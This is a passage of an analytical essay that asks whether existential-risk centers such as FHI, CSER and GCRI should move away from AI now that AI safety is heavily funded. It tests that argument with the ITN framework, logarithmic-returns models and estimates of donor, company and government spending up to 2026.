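# Whether existential-risk centers should still focus on AI now that many others work on it

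## Existential-risk centers and the case against their AI focus

Existential-risk centers are small research organizations that study several existential risks, which are risks of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. A global catastrophic risk is a risk of severe harm to civilization worldwide, whether or not it threatens extinction. Nearly every list of these threats includes nuclear war, pandemics, extreme climate change and advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Feder (2026), in *Multidisciplinary teams seek ways to mitigate existential threats*, counted only a handful of such centers and noted that studying a single danger, such as climate change or nuclear war, is more common.

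Some of the centers devoted much of their effort to AI when hardly anyone else took the danger seriously. AI companies, governments and large donors now fund AI safety, meaning technical and policy work to prevent severe harm from advanced AI. This raises the question of whether the centers should leave AI to them and turn to risks that still get little attention.

### Five centers

The oldest of the five was the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded in 2005. It started as a three-year project and lasted until April 2024. Its mandate was "big-picture questions for human civilization", and it spent its first few years largely on the ethics of human enhancement, according to *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, a history by one of its researchers (Sandberg, 2024). FHI then had three salaried researchers besides Bostrom. It reached about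 40 staff just before the COVID-19 pandemic, and by then AI dominated its work on technology. Its AI governance team, which began in 2017, grew into the largest in the institute and left in 2021 to become an independent organization.

Even the leading groups were very small for most of this period. Open Philanthropy is a large funder close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to find where money and work do the most good. It once listed seven organizations that worked on global catastrophic risks broadly. The two biggest, FHI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, each had a budget of about $1.1 million a year.

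The philosopher Huw Price, the astrophysicist Martin Rees and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge in 2012. Its first postdoctoral researchers arrived only in September 2015. According to its *About us* page, CSER has a full-time team of fourteen and four lines of research: biological risks, environmental risks, AI, and the management of extreme technological risk in general. In 2016 CSER launched a second centre nearby to work on AI, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, with £10 million for ten years.

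The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) is an American think tank. According to GCRI, Seth Baum and Tony Barrett founded it in 2011 after meeting at a Society for Risk Analysis conference. It specializes in questions that cut across catastrophic risks, such as which are largest and most urgent, and whether a measure against one makes another worse. According to its *2024 Annual Report* (2024), its team peaked at five members in 2021–2022, and Baum was the only core team member at the end of 2024.

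The two youngest centers grew out of undergraduate courses. At the University of Chicago, the astrophysicist Daniel Holz and the sociologist James Evans taught "Are We Doomed?" in 2021, and Holz later founded the Existential Risk Laboratory (XLab). The lab's founding date is unclear. Its summer fellowship has run since 2022, but University of Chicago Magazine's *Are we doomed?* described the lab in 2023 as still in the planning stages. That July, the Future of Life Institute's *The University of Chicago* (2023) announced $380,000 for a postdoctoral fellowship, courses and the summer program, with the eventual aim of creating a minor in existential risk studies.

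Stephen Luby, a physician, and Paul Edwards, who directs Stanford's program in science, technology and society, taught "Preventing Human Extinction" to about 100 Stanford students a year. Their initiative launched in May 2020, with $7,500 stipends for student summer projects (The Stanford Daily, *Stanford Existential Risk Initiative tackles global threats*, 2020). In January 2021 it received a further $1.5 million over two years, again for student education (Good Ventures, *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative*, 2021).

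The five centers focused on AI to different degrees. AI became FHI's main technological subject, but it was only one of four research areas at CSER. The Stanford course covered it alongside climate change, nuclear war and plague. Holz's 2021 course emphasized nuclear war, climate change and disinformation, and left AI "waiting in the wings".

Part of the difference comes from the centers' intellectual origins. *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* (Beard and Torres, 2024) divides the field's history into three waves. The first came out of transhumanism, the hope of transforming human beings through technology, and dealt with the risks of such technology. The second grew with effective altruism and its concern for the very long-term future. The third draws on disaster studies, environmental science and public policy, and focuses on global systems more than on any single technology. Bostrom's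 early work belongs to the first wave, and an institute with that background was likely to take up AI sooner than one that started from public health or arms control.

### What changed in 2023

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. Eight days later the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with existential risks, published an open letter whose signers asked AI developers to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. In early May Geoffrey Hinton, one of the scientists behind modern neural networks, left Google to warn about the technology. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement calling on the world to give preventing human extinction by AI the same kind of priority as preventing pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it.

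With those last signatures, the people who ran the leading AI companies endorsed the field's founding worry. This was a change from FHI's early days, when, Sandberg recalls, AI practitioners doubted whether there was any real science in AI safety, and FHI members began to publish at AI conferences partly to answer them.

Governments followed within months. In November 2023 Britain held the first international summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park, and both Britain and the United States announced institutes to test advanced models and study their risks. The British institute is now called the AI Security Institute.

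### The argument in five premises

The case for moving the centers away from AI runs as follows.

1. The centers chose AI largely because few others worked on it.
2. Many others now do.
3. The newcomers do the work the centers would have done.
4. AI risk has not grown enough to make up for this.
5. Other catastrophic risks remain neglected, and the centers can do more good there.

Therefore the centers should move effort away from AI.

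Premises 2 to 5 are about the present, and the conclusion follows only if all of them are true. The newcomers might be numerous and still leave important work undone. They might do all of it while the danger grows faster than their efforts. The other risks might be neglected for a good reason, or require skills that the centers lack.

The first premise concerns the centers' history and motives, and the conclusion doesn't strictly depend on it. A center may have a good reason to keep working on AI even if it started for a poor one, and even an excellent original reason may no longer apply. But the premise can make the centers easier to persuade, depending on why they chose AI. If they chose it because it was neglected (that is, because it received few resources), then by their own standard they should reconsider now that it receives many. If they chose it because they thought the danger enormous,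 the critic has to persuade them to accept a different standard.

### Did neglect bring the centers to AI?

Sandberg compares FHI to a greenhouse. The staff looked for neglected topics that deserved attention, showed that progress was possible, attracted able people, and let each topic go once it could stand by itself. In one of their earliest discussions, about how to set priorities, they decided to work where additional effort from FHI would do the most good. The 2016 mission statement required a research question to be critically important for humanity's future, "unduly neglected", and one on which FHI had some idea of how to make progress. An institute that follows these rules ought to leave a field when it fills up, so they strongly support the case against the AI focus.

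However, the dates fit poorly with the idea that FHI turned to AI because it was neglected. In April 2006 Bostrom gave two tests for choosing a question: whether it was amenable to analysis, and whether new insights into it would do most to help humanity navigate its future. Neglect was not a separate test, and the first of the mission statements reprinted by Sandberg to mention it dates from 2016. FHI had turned to AI years earlier. Bostrom began a book on existential risk in 2009, but the chapter on AI kept growing because the problem of machines far more intelligent than people turned out to be much deeper and wider than expected. The chapter became *Superintelligence* (2014). FHI held its first conference devoted to AI in January 2011 and hired two technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012. On this account, the institute turned to AI because of something Bostrom learned about the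 problem, and the number of other people working on it played no part.

FHI's first subject was the ethics of human enhancement. By about 2010 the subject still attracted plenty of academic and public interest, but its likely impact over the coming years looked minor compared with that of catastrophic risks and AI, so most of the staff moved on. Sandberg adds that FHI typically let go of established topics, so the example also partly supports the argument that centers should move on from AI now that many others work on it.

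Bostrom's best-known early argument is based on the size of the stakes, not on neglect. In a 2003 paper on "astronomical waste", which predates the institute, he reasoned that the future might contain so much of value that lowering the risk of losing it matters more than reaching it sooner.

The contrast is not absolute. New insights are easier to find where nobody has looked, so a test of "greatest payoff" also tends to favor neglected topics. Sandberg is also looking back on events he took part in, and such a history may make the choice of topics seem more orderly than it was.

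The case for studying AI at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) put the stakes first and neglect second. Price (2013), in *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen*, traced the project to a taxi shared in 2011 with Tallinn, who thought he was as likely to die in an AI-related accident as from heart disease or cancer. When the University of Cambridge announced the plan for a center the following year, Price argued that the arrival of machines with general intelligence might be a "Pandora's box" moment, and that although nobody could predict it with certainty, so much was at stake that people needed to understand it better. Price then turned to the lack of research, arguing that ideas that sounded like science fiction were left out of "serious" investigation and that, to the extent that the risks were real, this was "an additional danger". CSER's *AI — Can we keep it in the box?* (2012)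 also argues from the stakes, comparing AI to a suspicious package that might blow up in our faces.

A later remark from CSER supports the critic more. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, its executive director at the time, told the journalist Richard Sergay that existing AI was not capable enough to pose a catastrophic risk, but that many experts thought machines with general intelligence quite possible within a lifetime, perhaps by the middle of the century. He concluded that "at least some groups" should think about this ahead of time. If he meant only that somebody should be working on the problem, then other groups now meet that need, however large the danger may be.

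GCRI's founders saw questions that cut across different risks as the neglected subject, rather than AI. In *A Conversation with Seth Baum on October 2, 2013* (2013), notes the charity evaluator GiveWell took while looking into the field, Baum says that little work existed on such questions and that the way to learn whether more would be worthwhile was to try it. The notes mention AI chiefly as something the US Department of Defense might be persuaded to make safer, with the caveat that the risk was speculative.

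The Chicago and Stanford founders set out to fill a gap in teaching. Holz told the interviewer Liron Shapira in 2026 that students had wanted to learn about existential risk and make a difference, but there had been nothing to offer them. The field had no journal, no major and no real research community. Holz said that AI had always been part of XLab's focus, but he gave biological, nuclear and climate threats equal weight. Neglect by others was not the reason either center chose to work on AI. Both also covered climate change and nuclear war, which already had long-established specialists and would be unlikely choices for a center seeking neglected topics, although fewer people may have studied the most extreme outcomes of both.

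Neglect cannot explain why AI in particular grew from one chapter of Bostrom's book into FHI's main technological subject, because most of the other risks were neglected too. Around 2012, nearly everything on the centers' lists was neglected as a threat to humanity's survival, and Baum could name six organizations that worked explicitly across the risks. Neglect largely explains why people founded such centers at all, but AI's place within them depended on what the founders believed about the danger and, to some extent, on who the founders were. Tallinn, for example, was already alarmed about AI when he arrived at CSER. Money also helped keep AI a large part of the centers' work. FHI's funding rose substantially after the success of *Superintelligence*, and its researchers received $1.8 million in 2015 from the Future of Life Institute's first round of grants.

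Premise 1 is therefore too strong. The record supports a weaker claim, that the centers took up AI because they judged the danger very large, and that the shortage of other researchers made their own work on it seem more urgent. The field's growth since 2023 weakens the second reason but not the first. The original premise is closest to true of FHI, which adopted neglect as a written condition, but FHI has closed. A critic who wants CSER or GCRI to give up work on AI cannot rely on their founders' statements and has to show that an additional researcher there would now contribute more by working on some other risk.

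## What neglectedness means and how it affects the value of extra work

Effective altruists usually use the ITN framework to compare what a researcher would achieve on AI and on another risk. The framework has three factors: importance (how much good it would do to solve the problem), tractability (how readily extra effort makes progress) and neglectedness (how few resources the problem already receives).

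### Three ratios

According to *ITN framework*, an entry on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, GiveWell co-founder Holden Karnofsky developed the framework around 2013. In *Refining the goals of GiveWell Labs*, GiveWell (2013) planned to ask of every cause what the problem was, which interventions were possible and who else was working on it. It looked for causes that received unusually little philanthropic money for their importance and tractability. This version relied on judgment rather than an equation.

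The equation came largely from FHI. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher there, derived a formula for the expected benefit of a dollar of research in *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty* (2014), which gave tractability a mathematical meaning. This work may help explain why neglect became a formal test at FHI two years later. The careers adviser 80,000 Hours then published a version for general use, which 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* sets out as a product of three ratios:

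good done / extra dollar = (good done / % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved / % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources / extra dollar)

The first ratio is importance, the second is tractability and the third is neglectedness. Multiplying them cancels the middle terms and leaves the good done per extra dollar, which is the marginal value of money for that problem. Neglectedness depends only on current spending. Suppose, with invented numbers, that solving 1% of a problem does 1,000 units of good, and that a 1% increase in resources solves 0.1% of the problem. If the problem receives $100 million a year, an extra $1 million is a 1% increase and does 100 units of good. If it receives $1 billion, the same $1 million is a 0.1% increase and does 10 units.

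The equation is true by definition, whether or not returns diminish. The claim that crowding lowers marginal value also requires assuming that the second ratio stays roughly constant as spending grows. If a field became more tractable as fast as it grew, an extra dollar would do as much good as before.

### Other things people mean by "neglected"

Public attention is a poor guide to neglectedness in this sense. AI is in the news every day, yet 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* puts the number of people working on AI control and alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend) at around 1,000. News coverage may bring in money and staff later, but it doesn't change the third ratio until then.

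Another common meaning is low spending relative to a problem's size. Open Philanthropy uses the word partly in this way. It prefers causes that get less attention from other large donors, and within them it looks for opportunities with little support "relative to their importance". This definition works well enough as an informal guide, but in the equation it would count importance twice. It also excludes few causes. As *Everything is neglected* points out, nearly every cause receives less than it should because charitable giving is limited, so a donor learns more by comparing real alternatives. For an existential-risk center, those are the other risks in its mandate.

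A field may also have plenty of money but too few people, or plenty of engineers but too few lawyers. In a reply to Arepo's *Against neglectedness* (2017), a critical essay on the EA Forum, 80,000 Hours suggested measuring a field's effective resources as the square root of its funding times the square root of its talent. Under this measure, more money makes each additional person more productive. If each doubling of effective resources also brings the same gain, this extra productivity exactly cancels the diminishing returns, so the value of one more researcher depends only on how many the field already has. A surge of funding would then lower the value of a center's next AI researcher only if it also brought more researchers into the field.

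80,000 Hours warns that importance and neglectedness must be assessed for the same problem, and that narrowly defined problems tend to look better than broad ones. A critic who counts everything governments and companies spend on AI safety must therefore weigh all the harm this spending might prevent, while a defender who counts only the few people studying one kind of AI accident can claim only the danger from that kind of accident.

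### Why each doubling might bring the same gain

People usually assume that returns are logarithmic, meaning that each doubling of resources brings the same gain. Cotton-Barratt derives this in *Areas of endeavour* for a field with many separate problems, assuming that their difficulties range over several orders of magnitude, that hard problems are worth no more on average than easy ones, and that no single solution is worth far more than the rest. Suppose ten problems cost $1 million each to solve, ten cost $10 million each and ten cost $100 million each. If people solve the easiest first, the first ten solutions cost $10 million in total, the next ten $100 million and the last ten $1 billion. Each group does about as much good as the one before but costs ten times as much.

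In symbols, the value of spending a total of R on the field is a·ln(R), where ln is the natural logarithm and a is a constant. The marginal value is the derivative, a/R, so doubling total spending halves what the next dollar achieves.

A single large problem of unknown difficulty leads to much the same result. Someone might think a problem will take between $10 million and $10 billion to solve, with the answer equally likely to fall in any doubling within that range. Each doubling of spending then adds the same amount to the chance of success.

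Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *The law of logarithmic returns*, found support for the law in data on drug approvals, experience curves (the fall in costs as an industry produces more) and the history of research. People can count drugs and measure costs, but nobody can observe how much a year of work reduced the risk of human extinction, so the law applies to existential risk only by analogy.

### Dividing money between two risks

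Suppose that spending on two risks is A and B, and that the total value is

a·ln(A) + b·ln(B)

The weights a and b combine importance and tractability. If A and B are the amounts spent on each risk, the marginal values are a/A and b/B. When a/A is smaller than b/B, moving a dollar from the first risk to the second gains more than it loses, until the two values are equal. The best split is therefore A/B = a/b, so a risk with ten times the weight should get ten times the money.

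The figures in this example are invented. AI and another risk are equally tractable, but AI is ten times as important, so their weights are 10 and 1. AI safety receives $1,000 million a year and the other risk receives $50 million. Dividing each weight by funding gives marginal values of 10/1,000 = 0.01 for AI and 1/50 = 0.02 for the other risk, so the next dollar does twice as much good if it goes to the other risk. The table compares this case with three others.

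| Invented case | Weight of AI | Useful AI spending ($ million) | Marginal value, AI | Marginal value, other risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the field grew | 10 | 100 | 0.100 | 0.020 |
| After it grew | 10 | 1,000 | 0.010 | 0.020 |
| After it grew, with AI twice as important | 20 | 1,000 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| After it grew, with $600 million wasted | 10 | 400 | 0.025 | 0.020 |

Premises 3 and 4 of the critic's argument correspond to numbers in this table. If AI risk has doubled while the field grew (contrary to premise 4), extra work on the other risk is no longer more valuable than extra work on AI. If most of the new money funds work that does little to reduce the danger (contrary to premise 3), extra work on AI is again more valuable.

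Even in the case that favors the critic, the best split of the combined $1,050 million would give AI about $955 million, so the field as a whole should move only about $45 million, less than 5% of AI's money. But a center with a $1 million budget spends too little to change either marginal value much. It would do best to spend every dollar on the other risk, unless it was much better at AI work.

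### How far the assumption can be trusted

The example is sensitive to how fast returns diminish. Cotton-Barratt tried a spreadsheet model with 100 equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the last, and people working on all of them at once. Under logarithmic returns, marginal value would have halved as total effort rose from 1,000 units to 2,000, but it fell only by a factor of about 1.4. With 200 problems, which covered a wider range of difficulty, it fell by a factor of 1.9. In the invented example, AI receives twenty times as much as the other risk, which is a little over four doublings. If each doubling reduced marginal value by a factor of 1.4 instead of 2, the conclusion would reverse, and the next dollar would do more than twice as much good if spent on AI. Cotton-Barratt suspected that the slower decline was an artifact of a model that runs out of problems, since real fields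 usually find new questions as they grow. That seems right for AI safety. Still, a conclusion based on a twofold difference depends on exactly how fast returns diminish, which nobody has measured.

The logarithm also fails for fields that hardly exist. As spending approaches zero, a/A grows without limit, so the first dollar spent on an unstudied problem seems almost infinitely valuable. 80,000 Hours avoids this by assuming that every problem receives at least $1 million unless a thorough search shows otherwise. In *A cause can be too neglected*, saulius describes once seeing it as an advantage that seemingly nobody worked on the welfare of baitfish or of rodents fed to pet snakes, but later seeing it as a disadvantage too. The first person to take up a problem has to do the groundwork, such as learning the subject with no earlier research to build on. A center that moves one researcher to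 an obscure risk may therefore get very little for the first year or two.

Donny Feng, another forum writer, argues that most returns follow an S-shaped curve, slow at first, then fast, then slow again. Feng's example is solar energy. Investment in renewables, most of it in solar, reached $386 billion in the first half of 2025, yet solar still supplies only about 7% of the world's electricity. But solar panels became cheaper as factories made more of them, and research on nuclear winter or AI policy has no obvious equivalent. 80,000 Hours thinks diminishing returns are the norm for whole problem areas and that increasing returns are more likely within organizations. Increasing returns within a center would be a reason not to spread five researchers over five risks.

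Work on some problems has value only once the problem is fully solved. Arepo calls these "clustered value" problems and gives as examples eliminating a disease and making AI safe, if even a small flaw could be fatal. If such a problem takes a fixed amount of work, every hour contributes equally and crowding doesn't matter. Politics also has thresholds, since a bill that falls one vote short of a majority changes nothing. This argument against diminishing returns is weaker when nobody knows where the threshold is, as is usually the case in AI safety. The next dollar then has some chance of completing the solution, and if the uncertainty covers several orders of magnitude, that chance is roughly inversely proportional to the total already spent, as in the logarithmic model.

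Deadlines pose a bigger problem for the critic's argument. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt 2015) treats marginal value as proportional to 1/x, where x is all the work done before the solution is needed. Annual spending can therefore be a misleading measure of neglectedness. Suppose, in the invented example, that the danger from AI arrives in five years and the danger from the other risk in forty, with spending constant until then. AI safety will receive $5 billion in total and the other risk $2 billion, and the next dollar does four times as much for AI. This comparison somewhat favors AI, because a risk such as nuclear war could strike at any time during those forty years. But it shows how a field with high annual spending can still receive little total work before the solution is needed.

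Cotton-Barratt applied the model to AI, using rough estimates from a few FHI researchers. The median guess was that human-level AI was about a fifth as likely to come within twenty years as in the fifty years after that. But the later scenario would receive ten times as much work, and current work was better suited to the early one. The model therefore made work on the early scenario about three times as valuable as work on the later one. A second model, in which work today attracts more work later, favored the later scenario by about half. Cotton-Barratt concluded from the two results that neither scenario was far more valuable to work on than the other, and added that the analysis depended quite a bit on the logarithmic assumption.

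Timing also changes which kind of work is worth most. The philosopher Toby Ord, then also at FHI, argued in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) that people see distant threats poorly and that research done too early often addresses the wrong problem. Ord thought it plausible that specific research at that time had less than a tenth of the value of the same research done later, while work that attracted people or set the field's direction could have ten times the value. By the same reasoning, direct research on AI should gain value as advanced AI gets closer, which offsets part of the loss from crowding. Ord also noted that some research has serial depth, meaning that each stage builds on the last, so a late surge of money cannot fully make up for a late start.

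Newcomers can also make later work more valuable. Arepo notes that a field may need a lot of groundwork before anyone can tell which problems are easy. In AI safety, a government institute that tests models produces data that outsiders can study, and its staff may use a center's policy advice. The EA Forum entry describes "leverage", a replacement for neglectedness that covers such cases, which the philosophers William MacAskill, Teruji Thomas and Aron Vallinder proposed in 2022. Leverage is the effect, positive or negative, of existing work on the cost-effectiveness of additional work.

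Finally, other people's spending on a cause can be evidence of how much good extra money would do there. In *Is Neglectedness a Strong Predictor of Marginal Impact?* (2018), sbehmer imagines donors who share one's values and know all the relevant facts. They would move money until every funded cause had the same marginal value, so a low budget would not indicate a better place to give. Real donors know less and want different things, so a low budget is still some evidence of a good opportunity. It is stronger evidence when the cause is neglected for a bad reason. The usual example is that future generations cannot vote or buy anything, so markets and governments undervalue their survival.

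This complicates the critic's use of the growth in AI safety since 2023, because part of that growth followed new evidence about what AI could do. To the extent that funders were responding to real danger, the weight a rose along with the spending A, so marginal value fell less than the rise in spending alone would suggest. The logarithmic rule applies in full to the extent that they were responding to fashion or commercial need.

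### Estimating marginal value directly

Arepo's main objection is that the framework is unnecessary. Its middle terms cancel, so one could replace "% increase in resources" with any unrelated quantity and the equation would still hold. Anyone who could fill in all three ratios would already know the good done per dollar, so it would be simpler to estimate that directly. Arepo also worries that people treat crowding as a reason in itself against working on a cause. For example, 80,000 Hours' profile of climate change listed about $8 billion a year of US government spending among the arguments against working on it. An entrepreneur, by comparison, would hardly avoid a market just because a lot of money had gone into it.

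80,000 Hours accepts that direct estimates are better where good data exist, as in parts of global health, but argues that they are extremely hard to make for political advocacy, original research and fields with no proven interventions. Most of what existential-risk centers do falls into one of these groups, so a center that stopped using neglectedness would often have little more than a guess to replace it. But the objection is convincing for particular projects. If a center can name a study, say who would use it and check that nobody else is about to do it, those facts are better evidence of the study's value than the size of the AI safety budget.

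### When would AI safety stop being neglected?

A post on the EA Forum asked in March 2022 whether AI safety was still neglected. The question came up again after the release of GPT-4. In *What would it look like for AIS to no longer be neglected?*, Rockwell (2023) reported hearing well-informed people suggest that AI safety ("AIS") was no longer neglected or soon would not be, and asked for a public standard for judging this.

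Jackson Wagner proposed the most demanding standard for no longer calling AI safety neglected, which is that it would have to resemble the campaign against climate change or the American defense industry. Governments would spend hundreds of billions of dollars on it, perhaps tens of thousands of people would work on strategy and law alone, and many more would contribute simply because it was their job. There would be backup plans, and the world would be at least plausibly on track. Wagner also described a much lower standard that people might have in mind, which is that AI safety is no longer so neglected that it automatically beats every other cause, whatever a person's talents. A critic of the centers needs to show only that AI safety meets this lower standard. Even if AI safety remained tiny beside climate policy, a biologist at CSER could do more good by studying pandemics than by working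 on AI.

Another commenter offered 15,000 full-time scientists as an example of a possible threshold, without endorsing it. Linch derived thresholds by comparing AI with biological risks. Linch roughly estimated that the world spent about $1 billion a year on reducing existential risk from biology and, in 2022, perhaps $300 million on AI safety. Under the rule A/B = a/b, if AI is ten times as important and tractable, the two are equally good uses of money once AI safety spending reaches $10 billion a year. If AI is a hundred times as important and tractable, that threshold is $100 billion a year.

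Linch set a lower threshold for individuals. In the tenfold case, once AI safety reached $1 billion a year, a "moderate comparative advantage" in biology should be enough for a talented person to work there instead. The threshold is higher under the logarithmic model. With equal spending and a tenfold difference in weight, extra work on AI is still ten times as valuable, so the person would have to be about ten times as good at biology. Linch also warned that the figures depend on constant spending on biological risk, which is unlikely.

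In 80,000 Hours' scoring system, a problem loses only two points for every tenfold increase in spending, and the organization treats a difference of three points or less between two problems as a close call. A tenfold increase in AI safety spending could therefore turn a clear lead over another risk into a close call, but it would not reverse a large lead.

In a comment that June, Carl Shulman, a researcher associated with FHI, wrote that the thing to watch was whether media attention led more than a few hundred people to work on "the problem as such" and governments to give it priority over competing goals, such as winning a race to build AI. The attention COVID-19 drew had not ended the neglect of catastrophic pandemics. Congress had rejected a fairly good prevention plan from the Biden administration, and engineered pandemics were still receiving little notice.

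Vasco Grilo, another commenter, asked whether the rest of the world's efforts might matter too, even if each person outside the specialist group contributed much less. Shulman replied that in both biology and AI, people focused on the problem did whole categories of work that the rest of the world was not trying, with large effects. Shulman added that this specialist work had its own diminishing returns. If so, spending by companies and governments lowers the value of a center's next AI researcher only where it pays for the same kinds of work that researcher would do.

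## How much money and staff AI safety has gained since 2023

Donors, AI companies and governments all now fund AI safety, but each funds different work. Donors mostly support independent researchers and nonprofits, whose work is closest to what an existential-risk center does. Companies study the safety of their own models, and governments also set standards and enforce laws. Data on donor spending is much better than data on company or government spending.

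### What donors have spent

In 2017 donors gave around $9 million to AI safety, according to 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*. In 2025 a single funder, Coefficient Giving, gave over $400 million, and it plans to spend over $1 billion in 2026. Coefficient is the new name of Open Philanthropy. Its main funder is Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The growth since 2017 is therefore at least

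400 / 9 ≈ 44-fold by 2025

1,000 / 9 ≈ 110-fold by 2026, if Coefficient carries out its plan.

Both factors understate the rise because they compare one funder's giving now with every donor's giving in 2017. Longview Philanthropy, the Long-Term Future Fund and several smaller funders also fund AI safety. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate that Coefficient supplied well over half of the money through 2024. If that was still true in 2025, all donors gave a total of between $400 million and roughly $800 million, or 44 to 89 times the 2017 figure.

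The 2025 figure isn't public. Coefficient gave it to 80,000 Hours, which gets most of its funding from Coefficient, and the article's author used to work there. Still, funding is almost certainly growing. Julian Hazell, who left Coefficient's AI policy team in early 2026, also expected the field's grants to pass $1 billion that year (*What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, 2026).

Much of this growth came before 2023. Growing from $9 million to the $300 million that Linch estimated for 2022 took about five doublings, and growing from there to $1 billion took fewer than two. Under logarithmic returns, the value of an extra dollar fell by about 97% before GPT-4 came out and has fallen by about another 70% since. Linch's estimate covered more than donations, so donations may have grown faster after 2022 than this comparison suggests. Even so, a critic who says AI safety became crowded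 in 2023 is probably dating it too late, at least in philanthropy.

Donors have still given AI safety only a small amount in total, which 80,000 Hours' best guess puts at under $5 billion by the middle of 2026. That guess is based on Coefficient having given over $6 billion to all causes, more than half of it to causes other than AI safety. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) puts Coefficient's giving since 2014 at more than $8 billion, so the total for AI safety could be somewhat higher. On either figure, Coefficient plans to spend in one year a substantial fraction of all previous donations to the field.

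Individual grants have grown too. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that the nonprofit Redwood Research runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient. By comparison, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) once ran on about $1.1 million a year.

### Companies and governments

Nobody can give a comparable total for the companies, partly because so much of their safety work is also product work. A method that makes a model follow instructions reliably may prevent an accident, and it also makes the model easier to sell. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) gives this as the company's reason for keeping research on AI safety and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) in-house, and describes such work as having "both a public benefit component and for-profit value". Counting all of it as AI safety spending would include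 some ordinary engineering, but excluding it would leave out some of the best-equipped researchers in the field.

The total for AI safety funding depends heavily on what counts as AI safety. In September 2026, OpenAI promised $1 billion in AI tools, training and technical aid to help operators of essential services defend themselves against cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026). This may well reduce the harm AI does. But the commitment is about as large as Coefficient's whole plan for the year, so including it would roughly double the AI safety total without adding any research on how to keep AI systems under control.

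Government work on AI safety started from almost nothing in 2023. In April of that year, Britain set aside an initial £100 million (then about $125 million) for the taskforce that became the AI Security Institute, about fourteen times what donors worldwide had given to AI safety in 2017. The US Congress provided less, up to $10 million in the 2024 budget for the American institute, which the Trump administration renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. The European Union's AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025.

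These early figures cover different things. The British money paid for computing power and research as well as model testing. The American sum was for setting up an institute within an existing standards agency, whose other staff could help. The European headcount covers the whole office, which enforces the EU's rules on general-purpose AI models but also promotes the use of AI in industry and science. Only some of its staff work on the dangers that concern an existential-risk center.

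The institutes had to find hundreds of people with technical and policy experience who would accept public salaries. 80,000 Hours writes that many came from nonprofits and had trained in donor-funded programs. Researchers who move from think tanks to government increase the government's headcount but not the field's total.

### How many people work on AI safety

80,000 Hours' figure of around 1,000 people covers work on AI control and alignment. A count that the software engineer Stephen McAleese posted on the EA Forum in 2025 is more useful for measuring growth because it can be compared with McAleese's earlier estimate for 2022. McAleese estimated that the field had about 400 full-time workers in 2022, with 300 in technical research and 100 in other work such as policy. The 2025 estimate was about 1,100, with 600 in technical research and 500 in other work. The count covers organizations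 that work explicitly on AI safety, including teams at the large AI companies, but misses many academics who do relevant research under another name.

On these numbers, the technical side of the field doubled in three years, while the rest grew fivefold from a very low base. Most existential-risk centers employ philosophers, social scientists and policy researchers rather than engineers, so the part of the field most like them has grown fastest.

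The growth in staff seems to weaken the case for AI work far less than the 110-fold rise in funding since 2017. If returns are logarithmic and effective resources are measured with the square-root formula, the value of one more researcher depends only on how many there already are. An increase from 400 to 1,100 would make the next researcher worth about 36% (400/1,100) as much as in 2022. A roughly threefold increase in the danger, or in how much a researcher can do about it, would be enough to cancel this large drop.

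AI safety is gaining new people quickly. The training program now known as MATS began as a side project of students affiliated with the Stanford initiative, and its first round had five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, is quoted by Hazell as saying that the program now takes around 100 people at a time, several times a year, and accepts 4–7% of applicants. MATS reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. At that rate, two rounds of 100 people a year would add about 160 people to the field annually, although some of them would have entered it anyway.

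The field remains tiny compared with the AI industry. Anthropic has 5,300 employees, almost five times as many people as McAleese counted in all of AI safety. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company expected to net about $117 billion from its share offering and a private sale in November 2026. Coefficient's planned AI safety spending for 2026 is less than 1% of that. The comparison is loose, since Anthropic will spend the money over several years and not all of it on developing models. But including other companies' spending on AI development would make the gap much wider.

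The third ratio in the ITN framework doesn't include money spent on making AI more capable. AI development gets a hundred times as much money as AI safety, but this doesn't show that safety is still neglected. Spending on development can matter in other ways, because faster development may increase the danger or shorten the time left to deal with it. Those effects belong to premise 4.

Premise 2 is therefore true as a claim about numbers. Donors spend far more than they did, governments have built institutes that didn't exist in early 2023, and the number of people in the field has more than doubled. But the field has only about 1,100 people, so a center with fourteen people all working on AI would make up more than 1% of it.

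### Pledges and forecasts

Donors could give much more in the next few years than they have so far. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. A month earlier, it had committed 5% of its shares to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, subject to stockholder approval. The board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by 50% above a set baseline.

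None of this money is reserved for AI safety. The examples Anthropic gives are large donations to traditional nonprofits, direct payments to particular groups of people, and help for workers whose jobs AI disrupts. Anthropic's safety research stays in the company, outside the fund. The fund is a company that Anthropic wholly owns, so Anthropic decides where the money goes. It has ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving, which would exclude some of the advocacy that AI safety groups do.

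Anthropic's seven founders have separately promised to give away 80% of their shares. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, reports that each holds about 240 million shares. At the offer price of $83, the pledge is worth

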